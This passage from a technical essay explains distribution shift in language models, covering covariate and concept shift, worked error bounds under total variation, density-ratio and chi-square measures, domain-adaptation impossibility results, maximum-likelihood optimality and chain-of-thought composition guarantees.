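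Adding a date to the prompt changes how the shift is classified. Text from before the election contains few, if any, contexts that begin "It is now the year after the election", so adding those words creates a new or very rare context, and p* for the original context stays the same. The problem is now formally a covariate shift, possibly to a context outside the support of the training distribution, but the model still has no information about who won.

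An assistant can give an unwanted answer even when neither the world nor the mix of prompts has changed. Suppose someone types "How do I reset my router?" and wants instructions. On a web forum, the most likely continuation might be "Same problem here". A perfect next-token predictor would often produce that reply even if Q were identical to D, so covariate shift can't be the cause. The standard of correctness is different here, because the output is judged against the answer the user wants instead of p*. If we count the wanted answers as the outputs, this is concept shift between the training text and the assistant's job.

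Wording the prompt carefully can remove much of the difference. Hupkes and colleagues point out that stating the task in natural language in the prompt turns a change of task into a different kind of shift, which a model can handle without further training. For example, if the prompt introduces the next passage as a support technician's reply, instructions become a likely continuation, and p* for that longer context may be close to what the user wants. Supervised fine-tuning instead changes the training text so that the answer the user wants comes next.

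### The same question in an exam and on a joke forum

Suppose that the training text contains the same question, word for word, in exam scripts and on a joke forum. Exams account for 90 per cent of its occurrences, and the answers are right 98 per cent of the time in exams and 20 per cent of the time on the forum. If nothing in the context reveals the source, p* gives right answers a probability of 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 0.90. The probability should be 0.98 for someone who uses the model only for exams, or 0.20 for someone who wants to imitate the forum. A model that matched p* perfectly would have zero excess loss over D, but its KL divergence on this question for the forum would be 1.38 nats, counting answers only as right or wrong.

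The correct next-token distribution for the bare question depends on the setting, so this is not a covariate shift. Michel would call it a sub-population shift, since the proportions of exam and forum text have changed. If every occurrence came with a heading that identified its setting, such as "Final examination", the exam and forum versions would be different contexts, each with its own stable p*, and only their frequencies would differ. Hupkes and colleagues describe the same remedy for "it doesn't run", where a label that specifies the domain can turn the problem into a covariate shift.

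The difficulty is general, because text leaves out much of what determines how people continue it. Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer*, separates three distributions that people often confuse. The full conditional process gives the probability of the next token from the text so far, x, together with the circumstances that the text omits, z, such as the writer's goals, the facts of the situation and the institution where it takes place. The text-only law averages over those circumstances. The model's own distribution is an approximation to the text-only law, which is what p* has stood for all along:

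p*(y|x) = sum over z of p_full(y|x, z) × D(z|x)

In deployment, Q(z|x) replaces D(z|x). Even if people in given circumstances write exactly as they did before, the sum can change when the same words come from a different mix of circumstances. It is certain to stay the same only if that mix is unchanged, or if the text already contains everything in z that matters for the next token, a condition Corielli calls local sufficiency. The covariate-shift assumption is therefore partly an assumption about how much information the prompt contains about those circumstances.

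Others have reached the same idea. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) treats a writer's beliefs as a variable missing from the training data, so a language model cannot directly observe how people with given beliefs write. Michel cites Widmer and Kubat's 1996 suggestion that concept shift comes from some "unknown context". On this view, concept shift is a covariate shift in inputs that the observer cannot see. For example, two translators may follow different conventions because they had different educations.

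Corielli gives the example of a source that produces only 0s and 1s. In one hidden regime the digits strictly alternate, and in the other each digit is a fair coin toss. To simplify his model, suppose that the regime never switches and that both are equally likely at the start. After 010101, which has five alternations, the odds are 32 to 1 in favour of the alternating regime, so an ideal predictor gives the next 0 a probability of about 0.985. If the source is actually in the coin-toss regime, the right probability is 0.5, and the predictor's KL divergence at that point is 1.41 nats. This gap is not due to a statistical mistake, and more training data or a larger model would not change the prediction.

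Corielli calls this "false authority", which fits the coin-toss case but makes the predictor sound worse than it is, since only 1 in 33 strings that begin 010101 comes from the coin. The prediction is as good as the text allows and is correct on average over D. It becomes a lasting error when the coin regime is more common in deployment, because the same six digits then have a different correct continuation.

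Corielli also considers an outside signal about the regime, such as a retrieved document or the output of a tool. A signal that favours the coin makes it the more likely regime only if the signal's reliability exceeds the probability that the text alone gives to the alternating regime, here about 97 per cent. If the signal is right 95 per cent of the time, the predictor still gives the alternating regime a probability of 63 per cent. The model must also have learned what the signal means, so a label reading "joke forum" is useless to a model that has never seen such labels.

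Adding circumstances to the prompt makes p* more stable between settings. But the longer, more specific context is also rarer under D, so the training loss puts a weaker limit on the model's error there.

The objection to the covariate-shift assumption is serious for short prompts. A reader can't tell from a one-line question who is asking or why, but can infer much more from twenty pages of a contract. Treating p* as fixed is therefore probably a good approximation for the contract. It is probably a poor one for the one-line question, unless the developer's instructions, which usually come before the user's words in a chatbot, supply the missing context.

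### Detecting a shift

Nobody has an agreed measure of how similar two sentences are, as Michel notes, so there is no obvious measure of how far apart two distributions of text are either. A practical substitute is to train a classifier to tell samples of the two apart. If e is its error rate, with equal numbers from each, the proxy A-distance is

2 × (1 − 2e)

The measure is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it never errs. An error rate of 10 per cent gives 1.6. Strictly, e is the lowest error rate any classifier of the chosen type could reach, and researchers can only estimate it. Michel reports that the measure has been competitive in empirical comparisons at predicting how much a model's performance drops in a new domain.

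A large distance does not prove that the model will do worse. The classifier may have detected only emojis or a different layout, which the model might handle well. A small distance does not prove that the model will stay accurate either, because the classifier compares only inputs. In the election example, people ask the same question as often as before, so the distance on those questions would be zero even though the old answer is now wrong. Finding a concept shift requires correct outputs from the new setting, which for a chatbot usually means someone has to check its answers.

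The model's average log loss on new text is easier to measure but hard to interpret. It includes the text's entropy, so it can rise only because people now write less predictably.

Researchers outside the company that trained a model often cannot use even the classifier, because it needs a sample of the training text, which many developers do not publish. Hupkes and colleagues use the term "assumed shift" for studies in which researchers suppose, without checking, that training and test data differ. One of their examples is BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks. Its creators designed some of the tasks to measure generalisation, although the training data of the models they tested were not public. Tests with invented words, which linguists use to find out whether someone has learned a rule of grammar, have the same problem, because a researcher without the training text cannot be sure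 that the word is new to the model.

Public corpora such as Pythia's make the comparison possible, but only for the models trained on them. For most commercial chatbots, outsiders have neither the training text nor the users' conversations, which are private. If such a chatbot gets an odd question wrong, outsiders usually cannot tell whether the question was rare in the training text, absent from it, or common there with a different answer.

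## How far a guarantee carries over to shifted inputs

Someone who knew both D and Q could calculate the most that a pure covariate shift can add to the average error. That maximum depends heavily on how one measures the shift, because a shift that is tiny by one measure can be infinite by another.

Let L(x) be the model's chance of error in context x, and suppose it averages 2 per cent over D. Under covariate shift, L(x) stays the same and only the weights in the average change, from D(x) to Q(x).

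### Three limits on the average error

The change in the average error is the sum of [Q(x) − D(x)] × L(x) over all contexts. Contexts that are rarer under Q than under D can only lower this sum. Each of the others adds at most Q(x) − D(x), because L(x) is at most 1, and these differences add up to the total variation distance between D and Q. So

error under Q ≤ error under D + total variation distance

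The error is at most 3 per cent if the distance is 0.01 and at most 32 per cent if it is 0.3. The distance is small when nearly all of Q matches D. For example, if 99 per cent of prompts are random draws from D, the distance is at most 0.01, whatever the other 1 per cent contains.

The error can also fall, by at most the same distance. *Beyond H-Divergence* (2020) derives upper and lower limits on the error after the shift from the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. In its example, if the error in training is 20 per cent and the divergence is 0.0002, the error after the shift must lie between 18.6 and 21 per cent.

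The density ratio gives a limit that multiplies the error instead of adding to it. If no context is more than C times likelier under Q than under D, then Q(x) × L(x) is at most C × D(x) × L(x) for every context, and

error under Q ≤ C × error under D

With C = 2, the error is at most 4 per cent. By this measure, a shift can be small even if half the contexts disappear, as long as no context becomes much more common.

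The chi-square divergence is a compromise. Write r(x) for the density ratio Q(x)/D(x), which averages 1 over D. The divergence is the average over D of [r(x) − 1]², so a few high ratios do little harm if the contexts they belong to are rare enough under D. The change in error can be written as

error under Q − error under D = average over D of [r(x) − 1] × [L(x) − 0.02]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two mean squares. Here, the mean squares are the chi-square divergence and the variance of L(x). Since L(x) lies between 0 and 1, its square is at most L(x) itself, so the variance is at most 0.02 − 0.02², or 0.0196. This gives

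error under Q ≤ 0.02 + √(chi-square × 0.0196)

For a chi-square divergence of 0.25, the limit is 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.14, or 9 per cent. If the standard deviation of the error rates across contexts were 0.02 instead of 0.14, the limit would be 3 per cent.

All three bounds are tight, meaning that some model and some shift reach them exactly. Suppose a model is always wrong on a set of contexts with total probability 0.02 under D, and never wrong elsewhere. If Q raises the probability of that set to 0.09 and lowers all the others in proportion, the error rises from 2 to 9 per cent. The total variation distance is 0.07, the largest density ratio is 4.5 and the chi-square divergence is 0.25, and each bound gives 9 per cent.

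The bounds vary widely across other shifts. The table gives the highest possible error for a model whose error is 2 per cent before the shift. "None" means that the formula exceeds 100 per cent and so gives no useful limit.

| Shift | Total variation limit | Density-ratio limit | Chi-square limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users ask only about topics that make up half of D | 52% | 4% | 16% |
| One topic goes from 1 in a million contexts to 1 in 10 | 12% | none | none |
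| Topics making up half of D become 1.5 times as common, and a rare topic goes from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 27% | none | 10% |

The limits all hold at once, so the lowest one is the one that matters. The second row shows the clinic's chatbot, which gets questions about a rare tropical disease. Nine in ten of its contexts still come from the ordinary mix, which keeps the total variation distance at 0.1 despite the density ratio of 100,000. Because the 12 per cent is an average, it gives little assurance to a patient with the disease, and the model could be wrong every time on that topic.

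Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real chatbot, because nobody knows the probability of each context under D or Q. The classifier test for detecting a shift gives only a lower limit on the total variation distance. If a classifier can tell users' prompts from training text with an error rate of 10 per cent, the distance is at least 1 − 2 × 0.1, or 0.8. The best guarantee from total variation would then be an error of at most 82 per cent, which is almost no guarantee. Prompts and web pages look so different that a good classifier would probably have an even lower error rate.

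### Log loss and contexts that training never weights

The total variation bound requires L(x) to be at most 1, so it fails for log loss, which has no upper limit. Suppose 99 per cent of Q matches D, and the excess loss on that part averages 0.02 nats. In the other 1 per cent, only one next token is right, and the model gives it a probability of e^(−1000). The average excess loss under Q is then about 10 nats, although the total variation distance is only 0.01. The average would be even higher if the model gave the right token a smaller probability.

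A real model's loss may have a ceiling. If its logits lie between −10 and 10 and its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, no token's loss can exceed 20 + ln 50,000, or 30.8 nats. The bound then holds again, with the distance multiplied by that ceiling. *Beyond H-Divergence* includes the range of the loss in its bound in the same way. At a distance of 0.01, a shift can add at most one percentage point to an error rate, but it could raise the excess loss from 0.02 to 0.33 nats, about 16 times as much.

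The density-ratio bound carries over to log loss because it requires only that the excess loss is never negative in any context. If no context becomes more than twice as likely, the average excess loss rises to at most 0.04 nats. The chi-square bound carries over only if one also knows the variance of the excess loss over D, and a low average doesn't limit that variance.

A single context can make the density ratio infinite. Suppose Q gives a probability of one in a billion to a context outside the support of D, and otherwise matches D. The total variation distance is one in a billion, so an error rate of 2 per cent hardly changes. But the density ratio at the new context is one billionth divided by zero, so both it and the chi-square divergence are infinite. The average log loss under Q can be infinite too, because training puts no weight on that context and the model may give the right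 token there a probability of zero.

Researchers have weakened the requirement in several ways. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023) replaces the largest density ratio with quantities that depend on the functions the model is learning. Some guarantees then hold even where the ratio is infinite, as it can be when inputs take only discrete values in training but vary continuously in the test. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri proved learning guarantees for importance weighting, the reweighting by density ratios that Shimodaira proposed. Their guarantees allow ratios with no upper limit, provided that the average squared ratio, which equals 1 plus the chi-square divergence, is finite. Here too, a high ratio is tolerable if it is rare enough.

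### From language-model loss to a task

Saunshi and colleagues proved a theorem that uses a density-ratio bound to connect low log loss with success on a particular classification task, such as deciding whether a film review is positive.

A language model can classify a movie review as positive or negative by completing a sentence. We add "This movie is" to the end of the review and compare the probabilities of next words such as "good" and "boring". More generally, we can give every word in the vocabulary a weight, positive for words of praise and negative for words of complaint, then multiply each word's probability by its weight and add up the results. The sign of this score is the predicted label.

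A task is natural, in the theorem's sense, if this method would work well with the true next-token distribution p*. Specifically, for given numbers τ and B, some set of weights, each between −B and B, must achieve an average classification loss of at most τ when the scores come from p*. One suitable loss is the hinge loss, which is 0 if the score has the right sign and a size of at least 1, and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. The average hinge loss is at least as large as the error rate, because any score with the wrong sign has a hinge loss above 1.

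Saunshi and colleagues informally derive an intuitive meaning for both numbers. τ is at most four times the error rate of the best possible classifier, so it is small when the reviews are unambiguous. B is about 1 divided by the total probability of the words that reveal the label. After a bare review, the next word is probably something like "The", and revealing words are very improbable, so B is large. Revealing words are much more probable after "This movie is", which may explain why adding such a prompt helps.

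The coefficient γ measures the shift. Let Q now be the distribution of contexts in the task. Then γ is the largest number, up to 1, for which

D(x) ≥ γ × Q(x) for every context x

γ is 1 divided by the largest ratio of task density to training density. If γ is 0.5, no context is more than twice as likely in the task as in training. If γ is 1, the two distributions are identical. We can also think of the training distribution D as a mixture in which the task distribution makes up a fraction γ.

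For a model with an excess loss of at most ε, the theorem states that

classification loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε/γ)

The classification loss here is the lowest that any choice of weights can achieve with the model's own probabilities. The proof has three steps:

1. Take the weights that work for p* and apply them to the model's distribution p. Each score changes by the weighted sum of p − p*, and the classification loss changes by no more than the score does. By Jensen's inequality, the average change over the task is at most the square root of the average squared change.
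2. Squares are never negative, so the density-ratio argument applies. The average squared change over the task is at most 1/γ times the average over D.
3. In each context, the change in score is at most B times the sum of the absolute differences between p and p*, which is 2B times their total variation distance. By Pinsker's inequality, its square is at most 2B² times the KL divergence. Averaged over D, this is at most 2B²ε.

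Combining the three steps gives the square root in the theorem. The second step implicitly assumes covariate shift, since the same p* has to be right for a given context under both distributions.

In the most favourable case, B = 1, every likely next word reveals the label. With an excess loss of 0.02 nats, the bound then adds 0.20 to τ if there is no shift, and 0.28 if γ = 0.5. Doubling the density ratio multiplies the added loss by only 1.41, because γ is under the square root. But if γ = 0.001, the added loss is 6.3, which makes the bound vacuous, since a classifier that gives every review a score of zero has a hinge loss of only 1.

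The excess loss would have to be 0.00004 nats for γ = 0.001 to add no more than 0.28. The bound is just as sensitive to the wording of the task. If the revealing words have a total probability of 10 per cent, B is about 10, and the bound on the added loss is 2.8 even with γ = 0.5. The bound is informative only if B²ε is much smaller than γ, so what counts as a small shift depends on the model and the task.

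The dependence on 1/γ comes from the worst case, in which all of the model's excess loss falls on the task. If γ = 0.001, the excess loss on the task is then 1,000 times the average. Saunshi and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem that replaces γ with a coefficient that depends on the model's actual errors and is never smaller than γ.

Another version of the theorem applies to models that turn a list of internal numbers into next-token probabilities with a softmax, as nearly all language models do. In this version, ε is the gap to the best softmax model with the same word vectors instead of the gap to p*. Loss that no such model could avoid, which may be large if the model is misspecified, therefore does not weaken the guarantee. But this version covers fewer tasks, because the weights on the words must be a linear function of the word vectors.

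Neither version covers an assistant's free-form answer. The classifier also has to find good weights, which normally takes labelled examples from the task.

### Measuring only the differences that matter

Total variation distance counts every difference between two distributions, including many that could not affect the model's errors. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) use a narrower measure for yes-or-no classifiers. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on email from a group of users and then given to a new user whose email is different.

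They begin with a simple bound, in which the error in the new domain is at most the sum of the error in the training domain, the variation divergence between the two input distributions, and the average difference between the two labelling rules. Under covariate shift the rules agree, so the last term is zero. Their variation divergence is twice the total variation distance, so if the error in the training domain is 2 per cent and the distance is 0.01, the bound is 4 per cent. In *Lecture 2*, Tian (2024) counts the total variation distance only once, which gives the 3 per cent derived above.

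Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues point out two drawbacks. No one can estimate the variation divergence accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and it is needlessly strict, because it considers every possible set of inputs. A learning method chooses its classifier from some class H, and only sets on which classifiers in H can make mistakes matter. Their main bound is

error in new domain ≤ error in training domain + ½ d + λ

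where d is twice the largest difference between the two domains in how often any two classifiers from H disagree. If two filters in H disagree on 4 per cent of the old users' email and 10 per cent of the new user's, then d is at least 0.12. Half of d can never exceed the total variation distance, and it is often much smaller.

The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any classifier in H achieves on the two domains. For the spam filter, λ is small if some filter works for everyone, which requires users to agree roughly on what spam is. If λ is large, no classifier in H does well in both domains, and training on the old domain is unlikely to produce a good classifier for the new one.

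The proof compares the trained classifier h with that best joint classifier, h*. In the new domain, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or the two disagree. By the definition of d, the rate at which they disagree is at most ½ d higher there than in the training domain. In the training domain, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these limits gives the bound. If h has an error of 2 per cent in the training domain, ½ d = 0.05 and λ = 0.03, its error in the new domain is at most 10 per cent.

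Unlike total variation distance, d can be estimated from unlabelled inputs, at the cost of one more term:

4 × √( [2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)] / m )

Here m is the number of inputs sampled from each domain, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and v is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. With v = 10, a million inputs from each domain and 95 per cent confidence, the term is about 0.07. Making the term that small for a class with a VC dimension of a billion, which is plausible for a large neural network, would take about 200 trillion inputs from each domain. The bound is much more practical for simple classifiers than for language models.

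For this bound, a shift is small when d and λ are both small. Unlabelled data can establish only that d is small. Estimating λ requires correct labels from the new domain, which are missing when someone hopes to rely on the old training data.

### Why covariate shift alone guarantees nothing

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no learning method can in general avoid either of the two terms, even if p* is known to stay the same. In the paper's setting, a learner receives labelled examples from the training distribution and unlabelled ones from the deployment distribution, and can use them in any way. A small d and a small λ together are enough for success. If only one of them is small, no learner is guaranteed to succeed under covariate shift, however many examples it receives.

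The paper's simplest example uses points spaced evenly along a line. The training data are the odd-numbered points, all labeled 0, and the deployment data are the even-numbered points, all labeled 1. The classifiers are thresholds, which assign 1 to everything left of some position and 0 to everything else. Two thresholds disagree only on the stretch between them. If the points are close together, every stretch contains almost the same share of the odd points as of the even points, so d can be made as small as one likes. The covariate shift assumption also holds, because no point has two different labels. But a learner trained on the odd points will predict 0 nearly everywhere and be wrong on nearly every even point.

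Here λ is close to 1, and the example shows why it can't be dropped. Suppose the even points could be either all labelled 0 or all labelled 1. The learner's data would be the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. Whatever classifier it outputs, the error rates in the two cases add up to 1. So however many odd points the learner has seen, in at least one of the cases its error rate is 50 per cent or more with a probability of at least one half.

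The two distributions have no points in common, so their total variation distance is 1 and the bound permits any error. The problem does not depend on this separation. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues note that giving each missing point a tiny probability in training would not change the outcome. The density ratio would then be finite but enormous, and the learner would almost never encounter those points in training.

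A companion result shows that a small λ is not enough without a small d. Suppose training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and their label is 1 except between 0.97 and 0.99, where it is 0. A classifier predicts 1 below a threshold and 0 above it. The best threshold in training is 0.97, which is wrong only on inputs above 0.99, an error of 1 per cent. In deployment, all the inputs are above 0.99, so the error rises to 100 per cent. The density ratio is 100, so the density-ratio bound allows an error this large. A threshold of 1 would have made no errors in deployment and only 2 per cent in training, so λ is only 0.02.

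In this case, reweighting the training examples to match the deployment inputs moves the threshold to 1 and eliminates the errors. But if the deployment labels were 0 instead, the original threshold would make no errors and the reweighted one would be wrong every time. This second case violates the covariate-shift assumption, because the same inputs would have different labels in training and deployment. The proof avoids this by again using alternating points in the last hundredth, so that no input occurs in both distributions and either set of labels is consistent with the training data.

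This is close to the situation with text. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues observe that when the set of possible inputs is much larger than the samples, the same input is unlikely to occur in both the training and deployment samples. Any labels in deployment are then compatible with covariate shift, so the assumption doesn't constrain the labels of the inputs in hand. Long prompts hardly ever recur word for word, and a prompt that is new to a model is like an even-numbered point. The model can answer it well because of some regularity that connects it to earlier text, and covariate shift does not provide that regularity.

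Further assumptions help, but not always enough. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, Ben-David and Urner assume a strong relationship between the two distributions and a small class of classifiers, one of which is perfect for the new domain. Even so, the number of examples a learner needs grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. In some settings, most of those examples can be unlabelled examples from the new domain, which are often easy to collect.

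### What tightness does not show

Under an impossibility theorem of this kind, every learner fails on at least one pair of domains. The proof can use labels that no real source of text would produce. For example, giving neighbouring points on a line opposite labels is a valid counterexample to a general guarantee. In ordinary language, though, two prompts that differ by a comma usually have the same answer.

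The tight examples for the three simpler bounds are also special. They need a model whose errors all fall on the very contexts that become more common. The formula behind the chi-square bound makes this precise, because its right-hand side is the covariance between the density ratio and the error rate. If the two are uncorrelated over D, the average error does not change at all, however large the shift. With a chi-square divergence of 0.25 and the widest possible spread of error rates, a correlation of 1 raises the error from 2 to 9 per cent, but a correlation of 0.1 raises it only to 2.7 per cent. (This holds only if Q stays within the support of D.)

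For language models, the correlation could be positive or negative. Users may ask mostly about rare topics, on which a model probably does worse, or about very common ones, such as Einstein's birthday.

A small experiment by Saunshi and colleagues shows that a classifier can perform well even when the bound on its error is vacuous. They trained linear classifiers to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative, using next-token probabilities from a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. With the probabilities of 30 words or fewer, the classifiers reached 82.6 per cent accuracy, or 85.4 per cent when a prompt was added to each sentence. Retraining the whole model on the task gave 91.4 per cent without the prompt and 92.3 per cent with it.

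No one knows γ for this task, but film-review sentences followed by a prompt must be a tiny fraction of general web text, so the theorem almost certainly guarantees nothing here. The model did fairly well anyway. One easy task and one small model can't show how often this happens, and film reviews are a common subject. Still, one would expect this result if a model's errors are spread more evenly than the worst case assumes.

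## When the guarantee reaches further than the worst case

The film-review classifiers did fairly well even though the bound on their error was vacuous. A bound that holds for every model with a given average loss must cover a model whose errors all fall on the task being considered. To rule that model out, we need a further assumption about the model class, the errors or the task. Several such assumptions give much better guarantees, but some of them are hard to believe for language.

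### When the model class contains the truth

Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the model in a class that gives the training data the highest probability. That model also has the lowest average log loss, so next-token training is a form of maximum likelihood estimation. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves that no other method does substantially better under covariate shift if the class is well-specified, meaning that one of its models equals p*.

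In their setting, a model has d adjustable numbers, its parameters, and one setting of them gives p*. The learner gets n independent examples with correct outputs from the training distribution (the source, S) and none from the deployment distribution (the target, T). Its estimate of the parameters will be slightly off. Two matrices determine how much that costs:

- I_S, the Fisher information on the source, is the matrix of second derivatives of the expected log loss over training inputs, taken at the true parameters. If the loss rises steeply as the parameters move away from the truth, the data determine them precisely. For large n, the covariance of the estimation error is about I_S⁻¹/n.
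- I_T is the same matrix for deployment inputs. It measures how much a given error in the parameters raises the loss in deployment.

Multiplying the two and averaging gives, for large n,

excess loss under Q ≈ Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / 2n

where Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Without a shift the two matrices are equal, the trace is d, and the formula reduces to the classical d/2n. Ge and colleagues prove an upper limit of this order for finite n, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, once n passes a certain threshold. They also prove that for any method whatsoever, some true parameters make the expected excess loss at least Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/50n. Maximum likelihood is therefore minimax optimal, which means that its worst case is as good as any method's, up to such factors.

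A regression with one parameter illustrates this. Suppose that y = βx plus normal noise with variance 1, and that the inputs x are normal with mean 0 and variance 1 in training but variance 100 in deployment. Apart from a constant, the log loss is ½(y − βx)², and its second derivative with respect to β is x². So I_S = 1, I_T = 100 and the trace is 100. The excess loss in deployment is about 50/n nats, compared with 0.5/n without the shift. To reduce it to 0.02 nats, a learner needs about 2,500 examples instead of 25.

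The error increases a hundredfold here, but the bounds for arbitrary models would give no limit at all. The total variation distance between the two input distributions is about 0.8, and the loss is unbounded. The density ratio is also unbounded, and is already about 3 × 10²⁰ at x = 10, an ordinary input in deployment. The regression still works because a single slope determines every prediction, so the model cannot be right near zero and badly wrong far away. The counterexamples that Ben-David, Luu and colleagues built from thresholds depend on a misspecified class, since no threshold labels all of their points correctly.

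The theorem has conditions that a language model would struggle to meet. I_S must have an inverse, so every change in the parameters must affect the training loss. A parameter that matters only in contexts outside the support of D violates this. The loss must also have a unique minimum, whereas swapping two hidden units of a neural network leaves its predictions unchanged. (Ge and colleagues do get around a simple symmetry of this kind in one of their examples, where β and −β fit equally well.)

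The theorem also requires n to exceed a threshold, which grows as d³ for linear regression with a large shift in the average input. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters, so d³ is about 10³⁰, but it trained on about 300 billion predictions, which were not independent. Ge and colleagues derive no threshold for transformers and concede that one of their other thresholds may be loose. The true requirement could therefore be far lower, but nobody has shown that the theorem applies at this scale.

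### What importance weighting needs

Importance weighting, Shimodaira's method of reweighting training examples by the density ratio, gives an unbiased estimate of the loss in deployment. When the model class is well specified, this correction is unnecessary and usually harmful. If the deployment variance in the regression were 0.5 instead of 100, no input would be more than 1.41 times as likely in deployment as in training. Plain maximum likelihood would then have an excess loss of about 0.25/n. The weighted version would have about 0.38/n, because unequal weights use the data less efficiently. With a variance of 100, the same large-sample formula gives the weighted version an infinite excess loss.

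The comparison reverses when the model is misspecified. Suppose the truth is y = x² but the class contains only straight lines through the origin. In training, 99 per cent of inputs are 1 and the rest are 3, while in deployment 99 per cent are 3 and the rest are 1. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood gives a slope of 1.17 and predicts 3.5 at x = 3, where the right answer is 9. Importance weighting gives a slope of almost exactly 3 and so predicts almost exactly 9. It does this by giving each training example at x = 3 a weight of 99, so the estimate depends almost entirely on 1 per cent of the data.

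Ge and colleagues prove a finite-sample guarantee for weighting without assuming a well-specified class, but they have to assume that the density ratio has a finite maximum. They prove that weighting is optimal only for certain specially chosen classes and distributions. A developer can therefore choose between a method that requires the right model class and weighting, which requires every deployment input to be reasonably common in training. Weighting also requires the density ratio, which nobody knows for text.

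### Errors that do not depend on the context

Saunshi and colleagues keep the model class and instead make an assumption about the errors. Their classification theorem can use a refined coefficient in place of γ (1 divided by the largest density ratio). This coefficient compares the model's actual errors on the task with its errors on D.

Each choice of word weights in the theorem's classifier gives one mean squared error in the score over the task's contexts and another over D. The refined coefficient is 1 divided by the largest ratio of the first error to the second, across all weightings that the model's word vectors allow.

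Suppose film reviews make up 0.001 of D, and the model's probability for "good" is off by 0.2 in reviews and by 0.1 everywhere else. The mean squared error is 0.04 on the reviews and about 0.01 over D, a ratio of about 4. If no other weighting of words has a higher ratio, the refined coefficient is 0.25, compared with 0.001 for γ. In the most favourable case of the theorem, with an excess loss of 0.02 nats, using the refined coefficient instead of γ lowers the limit on the added classification loss from 6.3 to 0.4. If the errors were random with the same distribution in every context, the coefficient would be about 1 and the limit would be 0.2, as if there were no shift. Saunshi and colleagues explain that independence prevents the errors from accumulating on the task's contexts.

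This explains well how a model can do well on a rare task, but it does not help predict whether a particular model will. Calculating the coefficient requires p*. The coefficient also assumes the worst weighting of words, including words that the task does not use, so it may still be too pessimistic. The independence assumption is doubtful for gaps in knowledge, though it is easier to accept for small errors in the frequencies of common words. A model trained on little text about a tropical disease, for example, will probably make larger errors in contexts about that disease, and these are the contexts that the clinic's chatbot receives.

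### Unfamiliar tasks made of familiar steps

A task can be new while its parts are not. A model that has learned to translate from English to French and from French to German could translate from English to German in two steps, even if it had never seen an English text paired with a German one. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, analyse this kind of composition. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Their training data contain examples of each step but no complete chain. They prove that

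loss on the final answer ≤ (Bk / ln 2) × sum of the average losses on the steps

where k is the number of tokens in a step and B is the largest loss that a single token can incur, since they cap the log loss.

Until the first error in the chain, the model's text is identical to the correct text, so the chance that the first error occurs at a given step is no higher than the model's error rate on that step when the preceding text is correct. The model always picks its most probable token. If that token is wrong, the right one has a probability of at most ½ and a log loss of at least ln 2. Averaged over the k tokens of the step, the loss is then at least (ln 2)/k, so the error rate on a step is at most k/ln 2 times its average loss. Adding these bounds over all the steps gives a bound on the chance of any error, and the proof uses the maximum loss B for the answer whenever an error has occurred.

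With ten steps of 20 tokens and an average loss of 0.0001 nats per token, the chance of any error is at most 2.9 per cent. With a loss of 0.01 nats per token, the formula gives a bound of 289 per cent, so there is no guarantee.

The theorem assumes that each state, the text from which the model produces the next step, contains all the information that step requires, and that only one sequence of tokens is correct for that step. The second assumption doesn't hold for ordinary explanations, which can be worded in many ways. Even a perfect predictor of such text has a substantial log loss, because the loss includes the entropy of the text, and a loss of 2 nats per token would make the bound useless for even a single step. The result therefore suits rigid notation much better than prose.

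The training examples for each step must also come from the same distribution as the states that arise in correct solutions of the full task. When they don't, a second version of the guarantee from Liang and colleagues adds a term for every step. Each term is the largest difference any one model can have between its average losses on the two distributions, and it is at most 2B times their total variation distance. If the loss cap is 4.6 nats per token and each step has 20 tokens, a distance of 0.01 could add as much as 1.84 nats per step. The guarantee is as fragile under covariate shift between steps as it is under covariate shift between whole tasks.

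The theorem guarantees nothing about the text a model generates after its first error. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their treatment of generated text does not guarantee anything about the distribution of that text. They also exclude reinforcement learning and search, which many current reasoning systems use.

They tested composition by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to perform operations on strings of symbols, such as reversing or rotating them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers as the chains of operations get longer.

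| Training data | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps, model writes out its steps | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| Three-step chains, model writes out its steps | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| Three-step chains, model gives only the answer | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |

Writing out the steps helps. An operation the model had practised only in isolation also worked inside nine-step chains, with 67 to 87 per cent accuracy depending on the operation. When the written steps no longer recorded the full state, average accuracy on seven-step chains fell from 85 to 68 per cent, which fits the assumption about complete information.

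The top row is the closest to the theorem's setting, and it is the weaker of the two rows with written steps. If the chance of error per step had stayed constant, 91.8 per cent accuracy on three steps would imply about 77 per cent on nine, but the model reached only 22 per cent. Steps inside a long chain must have been harder than the steps the model had practised. One likely reason is that the state lists all the remaining operations, and a single-step example never has a long list, so the steps in a long chain would have been less familiar than they looked.

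### Learning from examples in the prompt

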